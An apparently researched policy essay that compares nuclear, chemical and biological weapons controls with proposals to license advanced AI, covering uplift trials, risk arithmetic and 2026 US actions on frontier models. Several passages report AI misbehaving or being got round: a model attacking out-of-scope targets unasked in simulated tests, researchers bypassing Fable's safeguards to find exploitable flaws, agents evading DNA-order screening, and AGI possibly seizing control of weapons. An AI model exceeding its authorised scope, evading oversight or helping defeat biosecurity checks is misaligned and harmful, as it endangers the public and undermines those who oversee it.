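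Inspectors can be thorough at declared sites and still miss a secret one. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium. The IAEA responded in 1997 with an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places, but only in countries that accept it.

Iran is the most serious current case. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but have had no access to the bombed sites. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, which is roughly the limit of its own powers.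 In November the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept the material in peaceful use. Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

### Sellers, reactors and secrets

Countries that sell nuclear equipment also control its export. The NPT forbids them to supply uranium, plutonium or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless the IAEA can inspect the material. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of sensitive goods. Companies apply to their own governments for licences to export listed items. The group's rules are voluntary, and in 2008 it made an exception to allow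 nuclear trade with India.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. A company must convince it that the design, the site and the operator are safe, and the public can contest the application at a hearing. The first operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and NRC inspectors work at the plant throughout.

The NRC also sets security rules for nuclear material, and its thresholds are lower than the IAEA's. NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM* puts 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, in the highest category. The thresholds are lower partly because the NRC guards against thieves, who might combine material from several thefts. The IAEA looks for governments that cheat, and has no authority over how they protect their material from theft.

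American law restricts knowledge as well. Information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them is "restricted data" from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Until officials declassify it, only people with clearance and a need to know may receive it.

Secrecy about weapon design has been harder to enforce than the controls on material. In 1979 the US government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, which the writer had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article. Secrecy probably still slows down a weapons programme, because a general explanation leaves out much of the engineering. But once the explanation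 was published, the government could not recover it as it might recover stolen plutonium.

### Chemical weapons

A chemical weapon has no single scarce ingredient like plutonium, since many of its raw materials also go into ink, pesticide or plastic. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore bans the weapons completely but regulates the chemicals according to how much ordinary industry needs them. It has three lists, called schedules:

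- Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, along with some close ingredients. A country may keep no more than one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection, and its government must approve the places that make it.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial uses. One example is thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in ink and which can also become mustard gas.
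- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a gas weapon of the First World War and now an ingredient of plastics.

The ban also covers chemicals not on the lists. Any poisonous chemical counts as a weapon if its owner intends to use it as one, so a water company may store chlorine but an army may not fill bombs with it. The members therefore do not have to list every possible poison in advance.

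Companies that handle more than certain amounts of the listed chemicals must report to their own government, which reports to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors then visit some of the sites. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, almost anywhere in that country's territory. No member used this power in the convention's first 25 years, probably because governments feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

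The Chemical Weapons Convention's greatest achievement is the destruction of old stockpiles. India's National Authority for the convention reports that eight countries declared them. Russia had roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The United States originally had ten years to destroy its stockpile but took 26. It destroyed the last of its weapons on 7 July 2023, and OPCW (2023) confirmed that members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes they had declared.

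Inspectors could verify only what governments declared to them, a limit that mattered in Syria. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people, about 1,400 by some estimates. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but did so within weeks under threat of American air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed.

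But Syria had not declared everything. The OPCW set up a special team to investigate the gaps, according to a glossary by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate that autumn. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. So the convention removed most of the government's arsenal and helped establish who was to blame, but it did not stop the attacks.

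The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of chemical weapons. In March 2018, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it. The OPCW's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019.

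### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It bans making or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The convention has no inspectors, only a support office with a handful of staff. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country or one of its allies may have a veto.

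Verifying a ban on biological weapons would be much harder than tracking plutonium. A few living cells can grow into a large stock within days, so counting grams would be nearly useless, and a vaccine factory uses much the same equipment as a weapons factory. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and military secrets without catching cheats.

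The Soviet Union was one of the three official keepers of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet it broke the convention on an enormous scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that secretly developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other countries were suspicious but had no right to inspect the plant, and they learned the programme's real size only when a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the army had caused the outbreak.

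Biological weapons have no international inspectors, so most of the practical control is national. In the United States, a laboratory that wants to hold any of several dozen dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and officials inspect the laboratory. Congress first regulated transfers in 1996, after a man with extremist connections ordered plague bacteria by post. It extended the rules to possession after somebody mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. Registration measurably hinders research.

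The anthrax letters killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory, who killed himself before he could stand trial. If the FBI was right, a registration system on its own would probably not have stopped him, because his work would have qualified him for a licence. The system could have limited how many people had access to anthrax and recorded who they were.

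### Screening orders for DNA

A laboratory can now get some germs by ordering their DNA instead of obtaining a sample. In 2006 a journalist had a short piece of smallpox DNA sent to a London flat, which drew attention to how little some companies checked. Customers can receive short strands within 24 hours and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) by EBRC, an American biology research consortium.

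Gene synthesis companies set up their own licensing system. In 2009 five companies that together made 80% of all synthesised genes founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. The companies compare the complete sequence of each order with a database of regulated germs, as ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* describes. They also check the customer's identity. SynBioBeta adds that they may supply a regulated sequence only to a verified government, university or industrial laboratory doing legitimate research, and never to a reseller.

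This is a market licence, which the companies enforce by refusing sales. They began screening a year before the US government published guidance in 2010. Screening was still voluntary in February 2026, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Consortium members had most of the world's capacity, so a customer who wanted to avoid them would have had fewer places to buy from.

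However, the system depends on every seller being careful. Companies must demonstrate their screening when they join the consortium, but the consortium does not test them again, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). A customer refused by a member can try a company outside the consortium. Screening also costs money, so a careless company can undercut a careful one.

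Even careful companies cannot easily tell how good their screening is. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* explains that a fair test is difficult to write because biologists disagree about which sequences are dangerous. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested screening in practice, with the FBI's knowledge, by ordering disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. They reported in 2024 that 36 had sent them. An attacker would still have needed the skill to assemble a working virus from the pieces.

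### How well the controls have worked

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. These countries had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and the United States and Russia held about 90% of them, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

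The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but it is hard to say how much. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection instead of building their own bombs. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence, to give up their weapons programmes. Many other governments never wanted a weapon that was expensive and likely to alarm their neighbours. Kennedy was also describing a danger he hoped to prevent, so the difference between the number of nuclear states he warned of and today's nine does not measure what the treaty achieved.

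There is better evidence that the controls on material and equipment caused delay. Countries that wanted a bomb had to go to some trouble to get round them. Pakistan built a secret buying operation, and the metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, later turned it into a business that sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His network ordered components from workshops in countries with weak export laws, such as Malaysia, and shipped them through Dubai. Libya spent years and a great deal of money on Khan's goods without getting a working enrichment plant.

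Yet Western intelligence services, not the licensing system, caught Khan. They followed his network and intercepted a shipment to Libya in October 2003, and he confessed on television the next year. His suppliers had exploited the fact that German or Japanese licence rules do not bind factories elsewhere. In 2004 the Security Council ordered every country to adopt export controls, though many have been slow to enforce them.

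The NPT's political bargain is in worse condition than its inspections. The 2026 review conference ended without agreement, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the latest failure to a deadlock over Iran. Many countries also complain that the nuclear powers are enlarging or modernising their arsenals instead of negotiating them away. The treaty still binds its members, but these countries will be harder to persuade to accept stricter inspections while they think the nuclear powers are not keeping their promises.

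The clearest success in controlling chemical weapons is the destruction of the stockpiles, because inspectors watched it happen. The Chemical Weapons Convention was only partly responsible, since in 1985 Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile. The success of the ban on biological weapons is almost impossible to judge, because no government admits to having them and, without inspections, nobody can say how many have obeyed the ban.

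Terrorist groups have killed far fewer people with these weapons than many experts feared, in large part because the weapons are difficult to make. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had trained chemists, plenty of money and a plant meant to produce sarin by the tonne, and it bought ingredients through front companies. Its sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. But the sarin used on the subway was impure, and the attackers released it by piercing plastic bags with umbrellas. The cult also tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, with no known deaths, and its anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

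When Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force and Japan had no specific law against making sarin, so the case does not show that the convention failed. It suggests that a group with few legal obstacles can still fail at the technical work, which makes the rarity of such attacks weak evidence that licences prevent them. A rule on sarin's ingredients might have made Aum's work harder, or alerted the police while the cult was still buying them.

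| System | Bottleneck | Who grants permission | Verification | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | National governments, for plants, materials and exports | IAEA inspections, mostly of declared sites | Iraq's secret programme, the Khan network, North Korea's bomb |
| Chemical | Key ingredients, and the skill to make and spread the poison | National governments, for the most dangerous listed chemicals | Declarations and OPCW inspections | Syria's hidden stocks and later attacks, undeclared Novichok |
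| Biological | Dangerous strains, and the skill to grow and spread them | National governments, for laboratories in some countries; DNA companies, for their customers | No international inspectors; national inspections in some countries | The Soviet programme, the 2001 anthrax letters, gaps in DNA screening |

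## Whether advanced AI should be restricted like those weapons

Plutonium and nerve gas had both killed large numbers of people before governments agreed to control them. AGI has no such record, so Carlson tries to establish its danger through short propositions with proofs in an appendix.

### Carlson's propositions

Carlson's Proposition 1 is that malevolent use of AGI is certain if nobody needs a licence for it. Carlson assumes that malevolent or incompetent people exist and can freely get AGI, for example through an app that lets them "just add goals". The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from these assumptions, since a malevolent person may never open the app and an incompetent one may mean no harm. With millions of users, though, it is almost certainly true, and criminals already use open-weight models to break into companies. But "malevolent use" includes a fraudster's email, and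 the same argument would show that malevolent use of telephones is certain.

Corollary 1A makes a much stronger claim, that malevolent people with AGI will destroy a large part of humanity, or all of it. Carlson reaches it by adding the assumption that some of these people would use AGI for mass destruction and that some would want to destroy the whole species. Her proof covers only the intent to do this, which is far from enough to succeed, as Aum Shinrikyo's failures showed. An attacker also needs the right materials, a model that supplies the missing abilities, and a target whose defences fail. The defenders might have AGI too.

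Corollary 1B is only the claim that there is a chance of extinction, because some malevolent people would be too incompetent to contain the destruction they started. This is more plausible, since somebody who released a contagious germ to kill the people of one city would have no way to stop it at the city limits. But a chance of one in a trillion would be enough to make Corollary 1B true, so a government can't use it to decide how much freedom is worth giving up.

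According to Corollary 1C, destructive use becomes more likely as AGI becomes easier to get. Carlson doesn't prove this separately, but it is the most useful of her claims. It holds unless wider access also makes each user less dangerous. If ten times as many people get access, but defenders use AGI to make each attack twenty times less likely to succeed, the total risk falls.

Carlson's Proposition 2 is that containing AGI is more important than containing the use of nuclear weapons. She assumes that AGI will control those weapons, along with power grids, transport, finance and negotiations between states. People might hand over control deliberately or by accident, or the AGI might take it. The proposition follows almost directly from this assumption, since anything that controls nuclear weapons is at least as dangerous as they are. But the assumption itself needs proof. In her main text,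 Carlson cites Proposition 1 as support for it, but it appears only under Proposition 2, where she takes it for granted. People can also choose not to hand over control. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is harder to rule out that people will hand over control by accident or that an AGI will seize it.

Even if Carlson is right about this, a licence to use AGI is an odd remedy. A hospital's copy would not be connected to any missile. A government that worries about AI in its launch system can keep AI out of that system without requiring anyone else to hold a licence.

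### A million users or a thousand

A formula makes Corollary 1C more precise. Suppose *N* people have access to a model, and each independently has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that one person doesn't cause a catastrophe that year is 1 − *p*. The chance that nobody causes one is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p* is one in a million, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 63% with a million users and 0.1% with a thousand. A licence that cut users from a million to a thousand would therefore remove nearly all of the risk, even if the agency was bad at spotting terrorists and chose the thousand by lottery. This is the best argument for licensing in Carlson's paper, although she doesn't put it in numbers.

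The result depends heavily on *p*, which nobody knows.

| Yearly chance that one user causes a catastrophe | Risk with 1,000 users | Risk with 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Experience so far gives a rough upper limit on *p* for existing public models. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and nobody has reported that any of them used it to cause a catastrophe. If even 300 million people had used it for a year with a *p* of one in 100 million, the chance of no catastrophe that year would have been only about 5%, so *p* was probably lower. But those models had safeguards and were much weaker than an AGI would be.

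Any estimate of *p* relies heavily on guesswork. If one user in 100,000 wants to cause a catastrophe, a fifth of those people could carry out the attack with the model's help, and defences fail half the time, then *p* is one in a million, and a million users pose a 63% risk. If each of those three guesses is ten times too high, *p* is a thousand times too high, and the risk from a million users is only 0.1%.

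The assumption of independence matters too, because everybody is using the same model. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the model is useless for causing catastrophes, and a 1% chance that it gives every user a yearly chance of one in 10,000. The average *p* is still one in a million, but the risk from a million users is only about 1%, because there is a 99% chance that the model can't help any of them. The risk from a thousand users is still about 0.1%. Cutting the number of users from a million to a thousand would therefore reduce the risk about tenfold, instead of more than six hundredfold. Testing the model first would be well worthwhile, since the result could show that nobody needs a licence or that even a thousand users are too many.

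Licensing also doesn't stop a licence holder who turns out to be harmful, such as the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. Licence holders may get a more dangerous tool than the public does. A million people using a model with safeguards and a *p* of one in a billion pose the same 0.1% risk as a thousand licence holders using the unrestricted version with a *p* of one in a million.

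Limiting the number of people with access also doesn't limit the number of AI agents. One company ran all of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. If a thousand licence holders each ran a thousand agents, there would be a million agents. If each agent had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe against its user's wishes, the yearly risk would be back at 63%.

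The UK's AISI found some evidence of this kind of behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model completed a simulated attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so checking the user's identity would not have prevented them.

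### What AI adds for a would-be bioterrorist

Researchers have studied uplift most closely in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) compares these studies. It lists a 2024 trial with 15 teams and another with 30 experts using Anthropic's Claude 3. AI made no significant difference in either. A later trial reported uplift of 1.7 times for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.5 times for Claude Opus 4.

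AI helps beginners most when all the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) with novices who had only the internet. Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems relevant to security, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and about 90% of them reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were probably getting less help than was available.

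*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work of growing a virus. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half of them, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

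Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to test this.

The trial could still have missed a real benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project.

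Some of the failures came from bad advice. For one important task, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. But in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found from the laboratory notebooks that only 29 people had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, so the success rate among them was 41%. That figure probably makes the practical work look too easy, since people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. However, the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the others, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

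Uplift also changes the value of a licence. The formula counted every catastrophe by a user as one that a licence could prevent, but some of these people could have succeeded without AI. In the example with a million users, the yearly risk was 63%. If AI makes each user 1.4 times as likely to succeed, as Hong and colleagues estimated, taking it away reduces the risk only to about 51%. If AI makes them ten times as likely to succeed, taking it away reduces the risk to 9.5%. A strict licence is hard to justify at the lower level of uplift and much easier to justify at the higher one.

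Better laboratory skills would probably not raise the risk of an attack in proportion, because an attacker also needs a motive and a way to spread the germ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The forecasters' record also suggests caution about any guessed *p*, since they had expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core sequence, about five times the actual figure.

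The newest trial adds little to the evidence. Reflection, an American AI company, gave 20 people either its own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3, and asked them to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model materially helps novices. But the result was not statistically significant and one participant's score was far from the others, so the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The participants did no laboratory work, although Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Comparing two models also can't show what either adds to an internet search, and Reflection was judging a product it wanted to release.

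Experts may gain more from AI than novices do. In its June 2026 system card, the safety report released with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. A hostile government or a rich terrorist group could therefore benefit before beginners do. There are far fewer such groups than ordinary users, but each has a higher *p*, and they are the applicants most able to fake a convincing laboratory or bribe a licence holder.

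Specialists disagree about how much protection the difficulty of practical lab work provides. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, argues in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that making a virus takes more than putting its genetic material into cells. But AI is getting good at troubleshooting failed experiments, one of the skills an attacker would need. On a test of 322 difficult virology questions, leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that AI agents beat the median expert at several design tasks, including evading the screening of DNA orders. Screening is one of the few checks that don't depend on the attacker's lack of skill.

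### What AI adds for a hacker

The evidence of dangerous ability is stronger for hacking, because a model can do all the work itself, as Mythos Preview did in AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. It does not depend on a person to carry out its advice skillfully, as it would in a laboratory.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the first of its models to reach that level. The April 2025 version of the company's safety framework defined this level as a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI assigned the rating itself. The rating is more credible because it made the model harder to sell, but it also advertised the model's power.

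Hacking is less clearly capable of mass destruction. NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage by an American government estimate, with no confirmed deaths. An attack that shut down hospitals or cut the power for weeks could kill many people, so past attacks may be a poor guide. But a model that finds software flaws is far less destructive than a nuclear bomb, even when it finds them better than any human.

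### The case for the comparison

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* generalises Carlson's worry. He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been white balls, which do good, or grey ones, which also do some harm. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. With billions of people able to do it, even a minute *p* would mean the loss of one city after another. We were lucky that the real materials are hard to make, and a later invention that is just as destructive may be easier to produce.

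Bostrom's thought experiment is a good reason to worry about new technology, but a poor argument for licensing. If people could make bombs in their kitchens, a terrorist could make one without a licence. Bostrom thinks such a world would need very effective policing, perhaps with constant surveillance of everybody. Licensing is useful for a technology that is dangerous but still difficult to make, as nuclear bombs are and as frontier models were in 2026. If training becomes cheap enough, AI could become easy to make, like the bombs in Bostrom's thought experiment.

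Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply the comparison to AI directly. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers. They match each part of AI to something that governments already control:

- Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and require a licence that names the recipient.
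- Developers would guard the weights of the most capable models as governments guard weapons secrets.
- AI companies would detect and refuse harmful requests, as gene synthesis companies refuse orders for dangerous DNA.

Their test for restricting a technology is more useful than the comparison. They would let a dual-use technology spread if it mainly helps defenders, and restrict it if it helps attackers cause a catastrophe. Biology fails this test because a germ multiplies by itself, while a vaccine takes time to develop and many viruses still have no cure. Software is a mixed case. Better tools for finding flaws may help defenders more than attackers when a program is repaired often, as Chrome is. The same tools may help attackers more at a water plant, which may run old software for decades because it can't stop for an update or because the supplier has gone out of business.

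Hendrycks and colleagues have a better version of Proposition 2. A superintelligence could upset the nuclear balance without controlling any existing missile, by helping its owner invent new weapons, find an enemy's submarines or shoot down an enemy's missiles. This makes AI a matter for governments as well as the police. But the danger then comes from the government or company that owns the most powerful system, and that owner would presumably have a licence. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to deter such a project with the threat of sabotage, which would be a very different policy from licensing.

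They also want the risk of losing control of AI to stay close to a limit from the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton said the chance of igniting the atmosphere must be no more than three in a million. If a government applied that limit to a thousand licence holders combined, each holder's risk could be no more than three in a billion. The physicists could calculate their risk because they understood the nuclear reactions involved. No existing test of an AI model can measure a risk that small.

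### The case against the comparison

AI is a general-purpose technology, and most people use it peacefully, to write code, translate documents or study for exams. Requiring a licence for it would affect whole professions, whereas a ban on private possession of plutonium inconveniences very few people because hardly anybody needs it. AI's dangerous abilities are also hard to separate from its useful ones, as with the hospital's security tool.

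Copying also makes verification much harder. An inspector who weighs 8 kg of plutonium knows that nobody else has those 8 kg, but one who finds a model's weights locked in a data centre can't tell from that how many copies exist elsewhere.

This leaves chips as the nearest equivalent to fissile material. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* argues that large amounts of computation, like enriched uranium, are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Chips may even be easier to control, because manufacturers can build locks into them. The essay proposes capping the computation used to produce a model at 10²⁷ operations, and the computation used to run it at 10²⁰ operations per second. The second cap would restrict very fast AI systems even if their users had good intentions, which licensing users can't do. The essay admits that both caps would become harder to maintain as hardware improved.

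A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it makes the dangerous product and stays behind when somebody takes that product away. Computation is also an imperfect measure of danger. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computation that goes into a model and its benchmark scores, but Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with far less computation. A bomb-maker can't use ingenuity to make up for missing plutonium to nearly that extent.

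AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter by Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that decades of work in computer security favour dealing with weaknesses openly instead of hiding them. This is a good objection to secrecy about software flaws if somebody can fix them. It is much weaker for germs, because publishing a way to make a virus more dangerous does not give people immunity to it.

### Which weapon each ability resembles

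The comparison works better for particular abilities than for AGI as a whole.

| Ability or activity | Closest weapon | Where the comparison works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping someone make a contagious germ | Biological | The harm can spread worldwide before defences are ready | AI supplies advice, and the attacker still needs materials and skill |
| Helping someone make poison gas | Chemical | The ingredients have ordinary uses | Public evidence of uplift is thin |
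| Breaking into computers | Chemical | The same tools serve industry and attackers, and most attacks have limited reach | Tools are free to copy, and some attacks spread by themselves |
| Training a frontier model | Nuclear | It takes scarce equipment at a few large sites | The finished product is a file |
| Acting without the user's permission | Biological, in a laboratory accident | One laboratory's mistake can harm outsiders | A model can take new steps to get around its controls |

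AI help with contagious germs best fits the comparison to weapons of mass destruction, because the possible harm is on the same scale and defenders can't simply issue a fix. The evidence that AI enables beginners to cause such harm is still weak, but it comes mostly from models already out of date. A government could reasonably restrict detailed help with dangerous germs before the evidence is complete, because few people need it and most of those work in laboratories that officials can check. It could leave help with the rest of biology open, including what students and most doctors want.

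Hacking tools need looser rules, closer to those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows chemicals to be used in industry and in research on protection. Vetted defenders also need hacking tools for protection, and there are far more of them than there are researchers working on chemical defense. Refusing access to nearly everyone would leave most hospitals without a tool that criminals may soon have, even though that policy works well in the formula.

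Something like nuclear licensing looks practical only for training, because a regulator can find the data centres and count the chips. Perhaps a few dozen developers would need a licence, which could include rules on how they test their agents. No one would have to decide whether individual users, such as students, translators or hospital clerks, can be trusted with AGI.

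## How the United States controlled access to frontier models in 2026

In 2026, no American law required companies to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier model. But in June the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models by letter, and Anthropic switched both off for all its customers. Later that month, a few weeks after President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary review system, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

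### The executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two months after Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Until then, his administration had resisted most proposals that might slow AI down. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

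The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

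The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. Developers don't have to take part. The head of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed this "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified test with the European Union's published criteria. Keeping the test itself secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them. But when the threshold is secret too, developers have to ask the government whether their models are above it.

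The order also directs agencies to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital that Anthropic passed over in April might therefore get the government's help, but it couldn't sue for it, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

The order's best-known clause says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't use the order as authority to require a licence, but the clause doesn't ban licensing, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

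### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The public got Fable, and partners in Project Glasswing got Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic split access to the later 5.2 versions the same way.

Researchers at Amazon found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* recounts that an official later told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

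At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company that a particular export needs a licence. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the excerpt quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reproduces a Bloomberg report.

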